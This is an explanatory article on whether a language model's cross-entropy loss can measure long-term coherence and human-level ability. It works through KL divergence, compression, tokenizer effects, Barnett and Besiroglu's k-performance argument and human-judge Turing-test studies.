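# Cross-entropy loss of autoregressive models as a measure of long-term coherence and human-level performance

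## What cross-entropy loss measures

An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Cross-entropy loss measures how well these probabilities predict real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A lower loss means better prediction. Developers train their models to lower this loss and check progress by computing it on text held back from training.

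People usually want a model to produce something longer than a token, such as an essay, a proof or a working program. One wrong token can ruin a proof, and it is far from obvious that we can judge much about the whole from a loss averaged over single tokens. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) first suggested that the loss could measure long-term coherence and, through it, human-level performance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, went further and proposed the loss as a measure of general intelligence that rival developers could share.

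### From single tokens to a whole text

The step from tokens to texts is exact, and it rests on the chain rule of probability. Write q for the model's probabilities and read the vertical bar as "given". Then the probability of a text of n tokens is a product:

q(x₁ … xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

An autoregressive model supplies every factor on the right, so it also supplies a probability for any complete text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the loss:

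loss = −(1/n) × ln q(x₁ … xₙ)

Suppose a model meets the sentence "The cat sat down" and gives its four tokens these invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The negative natural logarithm of 0.0002 is 8.517, which is also the sum of the right-hand column. Dividing that by the four tokens gives the loss, 2.129 nats per token. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) Multiplying the loss by the number of tokens and raising e to the negative of the result gives back the probability of the entire sentence.

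The average carries information about the whole text because each token's probability depends on everything that came before it. If a character dies in chapter two and speaks in chapter nine, a good model gives the speech a low probability. But averaging hides where the losses fell. The loss on "cat" was four times the loss on "down", which the average of 2.129 does not show. A model could reach the same average by predicting every token of a proof slightly badly, or by predicting nearly all of them well and failing on the two or three that the argument depends on.

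Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 8.4. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 8.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes its figures as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

### The part no model can remove

Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because people do not write predictably. Let p stand for the true distribution of the text. The expected loss splits into two parts:

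H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy, the average of −ln p(x), which measures how unpredictable the text remains to someone who knows its true probabilities. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over text that p produces. It is the extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions agree.

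A biased coin illustrates the two parts of the loss, entropy and KL divergence. Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time and the model gives heads a probability of 60%. The coin's entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500 nats per toss, and the model's loss is −(0.8 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4) = 0.592. The difference of 0.092 is the KL divergence, which a better model could eliminate, but no model can eliminate the 0.500. Someone who saw only the total loss could not work out this split, because a model that assigns the correct probabilities to a coin that lands heads 72% of the time has almost the same loss, 0.593, and all of it is entropy.

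KL divergence is not symmetric. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.105 nats, but swapping the two probabilities gives 0.092. A language model's loss is an average over text people wrote, so it penalizes a model heavily for giving real text a tiny probability, and only lightly for spreading a little probability over nonsense.

The entropy rate of text, its inherent unpredictability per token, corresponds to the coin's 0.500. No model's expected loss can be lower, and the amount by which a model's loss exceeds it, called the excess loss, equals the KL divergence per token. Defining the entropy rate requires an assumption about the source, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a stationary ergodic process, which roughly means that its statistics do not drift and that a single long sample is representative of the source. The loss on one long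 text then converges to the expected loss. They concede that natural language does not strictly meet this assumption, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back.

Nobody knows where the floor is. Every measured loss is an upper bound on it, and estimates come from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of models of different sizes. How much an improvement means depends on the floor. A drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 removes half of the model's excess loss if the floor is 1.8, but only a tenth if the floor is 1.0. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of its proposal, and expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will accompany larger improvements in ability.

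### Prediction as compression

The loss is also a compression rate, through a technique called arithmetic coding. The technique divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one per possible first token, each as wide as the model's probability for that token. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final piece equals the probability of the whole text. A binary number that picks out this piece identifies the text, and a receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover it. Narrower pieces need longer numbers, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) bounds the code's length at two bits more than minus the base-2 logarithm of the text's probability. "The cat sat down" has a probability of 1 in 5,000, which makes 12.3 bits,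 so 14 bits suffice, compared with 128 bits to store its 16 characters at 8 bits each.

Those two bits are added once for the whole text, not for each token, so for long texts the loss and the compressed size are the same measurement. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) concludes that training on the loss is training for maximum compression. Excess loss is the number of bits wasted by coding with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) adds that the receiver also needs the model, so a strict account of the compressed size would include the model's parameters.

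Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse, that a good compressor yields an equally good next-token predictor if its codes keep the texts in dictionary order. Without that condition, the equivalence can fail if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If they exist, some sources of text can be compressed to their entropy, while every efficient next-token predictor keeps an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length. For example, suppose a text gives a very large number and then its two prime factors. A compressor can store the primes and recompute the product, but a predictor that works from left to right receives the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. No practical model reaches the entropy floor on text of this kind, and nobody knows how much ordinary writing or code resembles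 it.

### Why two loss figures may not compare

Developers use different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. Suppose a second model treats "sat down" as one token and gives it a probability of 0.10. The whole sentence still has a probability of 0.0002, so the two models have predicted it equally well. But the second model's loss is 2.839 instead of 2.129, because we divide 8.517 by three tokens instead of four. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes perplexity per token as biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

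The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the number of bytes belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2

Measuring loss per byte instead of per token can change how models rank. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured open models on a mixed corpus of books, web pages, code and papers. Llama-3.1-8B had a lower loss per token than Qwen3-8B-Base, at 2.822 bits against 2.868. But Qwen's tokens are longer, averaging 33.8 bits of raw text against Llama's 32.8, so Qwen has the lower loss per byte, at 0.679 bits against 0.687.

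Bits per byte is not neutral between tokenizers either. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary roughly the same probability. A neutral metric would score these models equally, but on English web text the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse on either side. The standard method builds a vocabulary by merging frequent sequences of characters, so the vocabulary already reflects which text is common, and even a uniform guess over the tokens makes common text more likely than gibberish. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can avoid this bias if it also gives its best score only to the true distribution and gives equal scores to equal predictions. For a question about whole texts, bits per byte still looks like the right choice, because it scores the tokenizer and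 model together, and together they determine a text's probability.

Dividing by bytes doesn't correct for differences between datasets. Yuan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 2.507 bits per token on their mixed corpus, 2.540 on English PDFs and 2.778 on Chinese educational web pages. Loss also depends on how much text the model sees at once. Doubling the sample length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.822 to 2.748. OpenAI computes its published figures on its own internal code, and Pachocki warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on.

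A direct comparison between companies therefore requires the same text and either the same tokenizer or a conversion to bytes. Microsoft met these conditions in November 2026, when its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set, using OpenAI's tokenizer and with OpenAI's permission. The blogger thezvi quotes this announcement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and passes on a worry that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

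### Whose text, and which model

To compute the loss, an evaluator has the model predict each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it. If the model favours "dog" where the author wrote "cat", that mistake increases the loss for that token only, because the model predicts the next token from the author's text, which contains "cat". When a model generates text by itself, it draws each token from its own probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts the next token from the result, including any earlier mistakes.

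In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave models of up to about 70 billion parameters the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a coding problem, and followed the continuations for up to 1,024 tokens. On the human continuation, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly. On the models' own continuations, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty at each step, rose as the text grew longer. Braverman and colleagues had found the same upward drift in GPT-2 in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). Text with too much entropy tends to read as incoherent, so a model's loss can stay steady on human text even when its own output gets worse with length.

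Cao and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which have been trained to predict the next token (pretraining) but not trained further. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, still using the next-token loss, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks prefer.

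Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning make a model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama-7B had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than its base model's, although it predicted conversational phrases better. Yuan and colleagues found that prediction worsened most in recent models with elaborate reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises the loss on human text while lowering the entropy of the model's own text. They think this is how chat models manage long, coherent answers despite the drift.

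Post-training can make a model more useful while raising its loss, so loss is informative mainly about base models. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. Two products built on base models with the same loss may therefore differ considerably in ability.

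## How many tokens it takes to tell a model's text from human text

In 2021 Matthew Barnett tried to forecast AI by extending the falling curve of perplexity until it reached the entropy of natural text, which Barnett took as roughly human-level performance. In a later post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett points out the flaw. In a scaling law the loss approaches that entropy but never reaches it, so by this standard no finite model could match a human. Human-level performance must therefore correspond to a small excess loss above the entropy.

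To express the size of the excess loss, Barnett and Besiroglu convert it into a length of text. A judge reads text that comes either from a model or from a human expert and has to work out which. The better the model imitates the expert, the more text the judge needs. A model's k-performance on a task is the average number of samples of its work that a given judge needs to tell it reliably from the expert. For a language model, a sample is a token.

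Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example, treating each move as a sample. If a model has a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster, the grandmaster would need to see 250 moves, on average, to tell the model's play from another grandmaster's. Almost all games are shorter than that, so one game would usually not be enough, and they expect such a model to play about as well as a grandmaster, or better. This expectation assumes that a model that can pass for an expert has an expert's ability, which the statistics cannot establish. The example also depends on judging one game at a time. Ten games of 40 moves contain 400 moves, so a judge who knew that the same player had played them all would probably have identified the model.

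### The ideal judge

Barnett and Besiroglu begin with an ideal judge who knows the probability that humans (p) and the model (q) give to any text. Nobody could be this judge, because nobody knows p for real language. But the divergence between p and q is enough to calculate how much text the judge would need to tell the two apart, and the excess loss measures that divergence.

The judge uses the sequential probability ratio test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In a simple example, one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and another one-third of the time, and someone picks one at random and keeps tossing it. A head is twice as likely from the first coin as from the second, so every head doubles the odds that this is the first coin, and every tail halves them. The judge starts at even odds and stops when they reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds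 to 90% confidence. If the tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, the odds go to 2, 4, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the judge stops at the sixth toss and names the first coin.

Text works the same way. For each token, the judge divides the probability the model would have given it by the probability a human would have written it, given everything before it, and multiplies the odds by the result. With logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

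log-odds after n tokens = sum over the n tokens of ln [q(token | text so far) / p(token | text so far)]

A positive sum is evidence that the model wrote the text, and a negative sum is evidence that a human did. For 90% confidence, the judge stops when the sum rises above ln 9 (2.197) or falls below −ln 9. For 99% confidence, the threshold is ln 99 (4.595) in either direction.

When the text is human, the sum moves towards "human" by an average of KL(p ‖ q) per token, the KL divergence that equals the excess loss. When the text is the model's, the sum moves towards "model" by an average of KL(q ‖ p) per token, the divergence in the other direction. We assume for now that the two divergences are equal.

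### From excess loss to length

We still need Wald's equation, which says that the expected sum at the moment of stopping equals the average step multiplied by the expected number of steps. Coad (2020) proves it for independent samples in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*. We can therefore find the expected number of steps by dividing the expected sum at stopping by the average step.

At 90% confidence the judge is right nine times in ten. The sum therefore ends at about 2.197 on the correct side in 90% of trials and at about 2.197 on the wrong side in the other 10%, which averages out at 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.758 towards the truth. In general, with c for the confidence:

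expected tokens ≈ (2c − 1) × ln [c / (1 − c)] ÷ excess loss

This is Coad's formula for the case where both kinds of mistake are equally likely. Barnett and Besiroglu derive the same result, but one of their two equations, as printed, gives a negative number of tokens.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is a good test case because its developers also published the scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu use. Under that law, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25 nats per token. Dividing 1.758 by 0.25 gives about 7 tokens, so the ideal judge would recognise Chinchilla's writing after about six words. The constants listed with Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* differ slightly and give an excess loss of 0.23, or about 8 tokens.

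| Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens needed for 90% confidence | Tokens needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 18 |
| 0.125 | 14 | 36 |
| 0.0625 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 176 | 450 |
| 0.001 | 1,758 | 4,503 |

Because the excess loss is the divisor, halving it doubles the number of tokens the judge needs. Chinchilla's scaling law puts the floor at 1.69 nats, which makes the model's total loss about 1.94. Reducing the total by only 6%, to 1.815, would halve the excess. Dividing by the excess also makes the result sensitive to errors in the floor. The judge would need 12 tokens instead of 7 if the true floor were 0.1 nats higher, and 5 if it were 0.1 nats lower.

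The formula can also be solved for the excess loss that a target length requires. To go undetected by the ideal judge for 250 chess moves, a model needs a divergence of 0.007 nats per move. Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is 5,600 tokens long. To go undetected for that length, a model would need an excess loss of about 0.0003, some 800 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Human judges need more text than the ideal judge, by a multiple that Barnett and Besiroglu call the slowdown factor, so a model can deceive a person with a higher excess loss.

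Coad also proves that no other test with the same error rates can use fewer independent samples on average. This supports Barnett's statement that no judge could be quicker than the ideal one, but only on average, and individual trials vary a lot.

### Liu's version

Yuxi Liu explains and reworks the argument as a simplified Turing test. In the test that Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, describes, the judge asks no questions and simply receives one stream of text, token by token, until ready to announce "human" or "machine". Liu sets the threshold at odds of 10 to 1 and writes L for the model's loss and L∞ for the floor:

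T* ≈ ln 10 ÷ (L − L∞)

T* is the number of tokens a judge needs to tell the model's text from human text. For Chinchilla it is 9 tokens, compared with 7 from the longer formula. Liu's threshold is slightly higher, but most of the difference comes from leaving out the trials in which the judge reaches the wrong verdict. In both formulas, halving the excess loss doubles the number of tokens needed, as Liu also notes.

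Liu describes the judge's log-odds as a random walk with drift, which rises and falls before crossing a threshold. If the samples are independent and each carries only a little evidence, the standard deviation of the stopping time at 90% confidence is about three-quarters of its mean. So an ideal judge who needs 250 chess moves on average would correctly identify the model within 100 moves about one time in six. To nearly always pass as human for a whole document, a model needs a k-performance well above the document's length.

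### Large steps and rare giveaways

The formula assumes that the sum stops almost exactly at the threshold. This is reasonable when each token changes the sum slightly, but it fails when k is only a few tokens. For the two coins, whose divergence of 0.231 nats per toss is close to Chinchilla's excess loss, the formula gives 7.6 tosses. But each toss either doubles or halves the odds, so they jump from 8 to 16, past the threshold of 9. The judge therefore needs 10.6 tosses on average, and is right 94% of the time instead of 90%.

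A single token of text can carry much more evidence than a toss of these coins, so the 7 tokens for Chinchilla should be read as roughly a handful. Comparisons between two models mean little if the text of both can be told from human text within a sentence. At an excess loss of 0.001, each token typically adds little evidence compared with the threshold, and the approximation should be much better.

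*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) describes an exception. A model's output might be almost indistinguishable from a human's except for infrequent but obvious tells, such as the misshapen hands in some AI-generated pictures or an unnatural move in Go. A single tell then takes the judge from near-ignorance to near-certainty, far past the threshold.

Suppose a model writes exactly like a human except that one token in 1,000, at random, is a string no human would ever write. Its excess loss is 0.001 nats, because it gives every human token 0.1% less probability than it should. The formula gives 1,758 tokens as the length the judge needs. The judge actually decides by waiting for a strange string, and concludes that the author is human if none has appeared after about 2,200 tokens. On the model's text, this takes about 890 tokens on average, half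 the formula's figure. Sempere did not expect this assumption to introduce much error, and a factor of two is tolerable for the length alone. The assumption matters more for the quality of the work, because one strange string can break a program even if the other 999 tokens are perfect.

### Tokens that depend on one another

Unlike coin tosses, tokens depend on the text before them. The judge can still add up the log-odds token by token, because the chain rule splits the probability of a whole text into conditional probabilities. But Wald's equation no longer applies, because the average step can change with the preceding text.

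Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by assuming that language is stationary and ergodic. By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, the average log-odds per token then converges to the excess loss as the text grows, just as it would with independent tokens, so they reuse the formula. But the theorem only covers the limit of infinitely long text. It does not establish how long a text has to be before the average settles, so it does not support a figure of 7 tokens.

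The assumption is weak because an ergodic speaker, as Liu explains, never gets stuck in one part of the language, but real documents do. A file that begins as Python code usually stays Python code. Liu notes that a non-ergodic speaker can be treated as a collection of ergodic ones, so the theorem still applies, but each kind of text then has its own excess loss and its own k. A k calculated from the average loss may describe none of them well. Suppose half of all documents have an excess loss of 0.1 and half have 0.4. The average is Chinchilla's 0.25, for which the formula gives 7 tokens, but the judge needs 18 tokens for the first kind and 4 for the second, an average of 11.

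The same problem arises within a document. The formula uses one excess loss for every position, but a model's story might begin almost perfectly and become incoherent later. If the excess loss were 0.05 nats per token over the first 100 tokens and 0.45 over the next 100, the average would again be 0.25, but the judge would need about 35 tokens instead of 7. If the two halves were swapped, the judge would need only 4 tokens.

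Cao and colleagues note that the flat loss they measured on human text agrees with earlier work showing that the entropy of human writing stays level through a text. This supports treating human text as stationary over about 1,000 tokens. The excess loss could still change, because the measured loss is the sum of the excess loss and the entropy. As a story develops, a reader who has followed it closely may find it easier to predict, while a model that uses distant context poorly gains less. The entropy would then fall and the excess loss would rise, and their sum could stay flat. Separating the two requires knowing the entropy at each position.

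A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that assuming stationarity and ergodicity may hide much of the difficulty of writing like a human. People write in response to events outside the text, and to earlier text that no longer fits in the model's context. A weather report, for example, depends on the weather. A judge who was outdoors that day can reject a plausible but wrong report that a judge with only the text would accept, and so may identify the model sooner than the formula predicts. Once the judge knows what the text is about, some of the loss attributed to the unpredictability of text becomes a fault in the model. The reader concluded that the assumptions probably make Barnett's forecasts too early, which seems right for tasks where someone will check the output against the world.

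Sempere had a related doubt about science. It is unclear whether a paper containing a new discovery comes from the texts people have written, the ones they will write, or all those they could write. A model's training data includes only texts already written. Barnett replied to a similar comment that the aim is to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that models can already produce original work such as poems. His reply gives a reason to be interested in k, but leaves open whether a loss on existing papers gives the right k for new ones.

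### Whose text the judge reads

The assumption that the two divergences are equal is harder to defend. By definition, k-performance counts tokens of the model's output, so the formula should use KL(q ‖ p), the average evidence per token when the model is writing. The excess loss on human text is KL(p ‖ q), the average evidence per token when a human is writing. Substituting it gives a slightly different quantity, the number of tokens the ideal judge would need to recognise a human.

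The direction of the divergence hardly matters when the two distributions are close. For coins that land heads 80% and 79% of the time, the two divergences are 0.000305 and 0.000309 nats. They can differ much more for language, because giving some probability to text no human would write barely raises a model's loss. For the one-in-a-thousand string, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.001 and KL(q ‖ p) is infinite. Putting the correct divergence, KL(q ‖ p), into the formula would then give zero tokens. The real average is 890, so this is a worse answer than the incorrect divergence gave.

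Liu is more explicit about this than Barnett and Besiroglu. For text that the machine writes, Liu replaces the loss L with L′, the loss a human would have when predicting that text, and the floor L∞ with L′∞, the text's entropy rate. Liu assumes that L′ is about equal to L, and L′∞ to L∞, when the machine is close enough to the human.

Researchers can measure L′∞ using only the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 (3.17 nats) on real text and 61.2 (4.11 nats) on text it had generated. L∞ cannot be higher than the loss on real text, so GPT-2's L′∞ was at least 0.95 nats above L∞, a gap nearly four times Chinchilla's excess loss.

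GPT-2 is an old, small model, but on prose the gap is nearly as large in much bigger models. Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of each model's output with its loss on human text. For Wikipedia passages and stories, the difference shrank only as model size to the power of about −0.05. For code the exponent was about −0.3, a moderate improvement. They calculate that even with an exponent of −0.10, reducing the difference tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. On this evidence, the base models they tested were not close enough to human prose for Liu's approximation to hold, and making them larger narrowed the gap only slowly.

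This still does not give KL(q ‖ p), which equals L′ minus L′∞. Measuring L′ would require the probability that humans would have written each piece of the model's text, which nobody knows. L′ and L′∞ could both be far from their human counterparts even if the difference between them were modest. The entropy of a model's output also rises with length, so the model is not a stationary source, at least over the first 1,000 tokens or so. The evidence per token probably rises too as the text becomes less like human writing. If so, doubling k requires cutting the average divergence near the start of the output by more than half.

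People rarely read text sampled directly from q. Developers usually have a model avoid its least likely tokens, and Cao and colleagues describe several standard ways of doing so. Some set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Human writers sometimes use those tokens, so the modified model's loss on human text is infinite, and the formula gives a k of zero. Yet the modified model's text usually reads better than the original's, and a judge may well need more of it to recognize it as machine-written.

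## Human judges, and whether passing for human shows human ability

People need more text than the ideal judge because they do not know how likely a human or the model is to write each token. Barnett and Besiroglu propose two simple models of a human judge, and both lead to the slowdown factor.

### Slow updating and partial attention

A slow-updating judge takes in all the evidence but responds to it too weakly:

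change in the judge's log-odds = ideal change ÷ slowdown factor

A partly attentive judge responds correctly to some of the evidence and overlooks the rest. The attending fraction is the probability that the judge notices any given piece of evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of deciding whether an artist or a model made a picture. People look for visible artefacts, but a difference in a single pixel could be strong evidence to an ideal judge.

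A judge who notices one token in 50 moves towards a verdict at the same average speed as a judge who notices every token but updates at a fiftieth of the proper rate. The slowdown factor is 1 divided by the fraction of tokens noticed, so here it is 50. This makes k 50 times larger, so the 7 tokens that the ideal judge needs for Chinchilla become about 350.

The factor is a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu collected estimates from the Epoch team and averaged them into a distribution with a 15th percentile of 9.85 and an 85th of 289, which puts the median at about 53. For Chinchilla, factors in this range give lengths of about 70 to 2,000 tokens.

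They treat the two models as interchangeable because the average update is the same, but the models differ in accuracy. At a reported confidence of 90%, a partly attentive judge is right 90% of the time, while a slow updater with a factor of 50 has gathered 50 times the evidence that 90% confidence requires and is almost never wrong.

Suppose an experimenter shows people a fixed length of text and asks whether a human wrote it. A judge who updates too slowly does as well as the ideal judge, because dividing the log-odds by 50 does not change their sign. So if people do badly on such a test, they must have missed or misread evidence.

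### Measuring the factor

Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers read a text written by either people or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. They earn rewards for deciding quickly and for being right about 90% of the time. The slowdown factor is the average length they need divided by the length the ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with other models would test the prediction that the factor is constant.

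Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. One obstacle is that the ideal judge's figure depends on the true distribution of human text, which nobody knows. The rewards would also change what the experiment measures. A judge who updates slowly would stop sooner after learning that their "90%" verdicts were always right, so with enough practice the factor would mostly reflect missed evidence.

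The closest study is *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019). Raters saw the first 16 tokens of a passage, which was either web text or the output of a GPT-2 base model with 774 million parameters, and judged whether a human or a machine had written it. After each verdict, the researchers doubled the length and asked again, up to 192 tokens. Workers from an online marketplace were right only about half the time even at full length. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group reached 71.4%, and the best of them reached 85% or more. Accuracy rose with length, as both models of the judge predict.

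These results allow a rough estimate of the factor. Suppose GPT-2's text gave an ideal judge 0.25 nats of evidence per token, which is Chinchilla's excess loss. GPT-2 was a weaker model, so the true figure was probably higher. A 192-token passage would then give the judge 48 nats. If the evidence arrives in many small pieces, a judge needs only about 0.6 nats to be right 71% of the time, so the students used about 1/80 of the available evidence. That is within Barnett and Besiroglu's range, but it could easily be several times too high or too low, because the 0.25 is an assumption.

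Ippolito and colleagues also trained classifiers on about 250,000 passages of each kind, and compared three ways of sampling from GPT-2.

| Tokens available at each step | Students right | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 71% | 79% |
| The likeliest tokens that together have 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| The 40 likeliest tokens | 64% | 88% |

Restricting GPT-2 to its 40 most likely tokens at each step made its text harder for people to recognise as machine-written, but easier for the classifier. People notice contradictions and absurdities, which mostly come from unlikely tokens, but miss the slight overuse of common words, which the classifier detects easily. By the same calculation as before, the classifier extracted about twice as much evidence as the students when all tokens were available, and about 11 times as much when only 40 were. This counts against a constant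 slowdown factor. People overlook particular kinds of evidence rather than a random sample, so the factor depends on what is wrong with the text.

The slowdown factor also depends heavily on the reader. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether people could tell if news articles of about 500 words were written by a model. Around 80 American participants took the test for each of two models. They were right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles and 88% of the time about those of a deliberately bad control model. If GPT-3's text also contained 0.25 nats of evidence per token, the slowdown factor would be in the tens of thousands. The exact number means little because accuracy was so close to 50%, but it is far outside the range that the Epoch team expected.

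A judge with access to a model's probabilities needs much less text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a statistical test that uses these probabilities. The test's performance levelled off after 20 to 30 tokens on news and creative writing, and after 50 to 100 tokens on factual passages, where human and model text are more alike.

### Tests of chatbots

Recent studies of human judges mostly use chatbots. The best known is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

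Some of the systems received a persona prompt describing an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. With this prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

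A judge who updates slowly or misses evidence should still do no worse than guessing. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona picked the real person only 27% of the time. They had evidence but took it to point to the wrong one, and no slowdown factor can represent that error.

The transcripts contained enough evidence for judges to do much better than the human interrogators did. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of these conversations. The original interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, judged 89% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% correctly. The persona prompt reduced Opus's accuracy from 96% to 59% but hardly affected GPTZero's. The best automated judges were released after the chatbots they judged, so their developers may have trained them on those chatbots'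 output. GPTZero's accuracy was only 59% on ELIZA, whose replies are unlike a language model's.

Several studies found that people do no better with longer conversations, although they should if the slowdown factor were constant. Hager and colleagues found human accuracy near chance at most lengths. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell which group discussion was written by humans, reports no significant effect of length, and accuracy near chance at 16 posts. *Human or Machine?* (2026) also reports no significant trend with length for spoken dialogue, although speech was much easier to judge. In English, people judged the best system to be human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. These results are weak evidence against a constant factor, because long conversations were rare in some of the data and interrogators could end a live game as soon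 as they had decided.

Experience with chatbots matters more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to judge 300 articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by chatbots. In the first batch, four people who seldom or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles, but also about 52% of the human ones. A fifth, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost always right, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The majority vote of these five experts was wrong about one of the 300 articles. In a batch from OpenAI's o1-pro that the researchers had disguised to sound more human, the majority vote was right about every AI article, although one of the five experts caught none of them. The automated detector GPTZero flagged 47% of that batch.

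Some judges know the person being imitated. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate one of themselves from ten years of private messages, and tested it on that author's friends and colleagues. Judges preferred the system to a friend imitating the same author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author to the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study is mainly useful as a harder test that larger experiments could use.

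These chatbot studies bear only indirectly on the argument from loss, which is about base models. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it was given a persona, although its base model, and therefore its pretraining loss, stayed the same. Such studies can underestimate a base model's ability, because the experts in Russell and colleagues' study relied on words such as "crucial" and on vaguely optimistic conclusions, which probably owe more to post-training than to the base model's prediction errors. They can also overestimate it, because a good prompt can hide weaknesses that longer or more varied text would reveal. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 studies are closer to what Barnett and Besiroglu need, but those models are now very old.

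### From passing to competence

Suppose a model does pass for an expert. Barnett and Besiroglu infer that it has at least the expert's ability, which they shorten to "indistinguishability implies competence". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The judge cannot reliably tell the model's work from an expert's within k tokens.
2. A complete piece of work fits within k tokens.
3. If the model's work were worse than the expert's, the text would differ in a way the judge could detect.
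4. Anything that reliably produces new work as good as an expert's has the expert's ability at that task, however it does so.

The third premise can be made exact for an ideal judge. Suppose 90% of human programs compile and only 70% of the model's do. A judge who answers "human" whenever a program compiles is right about 90% of the human programs and 30% of the model's, which is 60% overall. If no judge can be right more than 60% of the time, no feature of the text can be more than 20 percentage points more common in one source than in the other. If no judge can beat 55%, the limit is 10 points. A human judge's failure doesn't establish such a limit, because a better judge might have succeeded.

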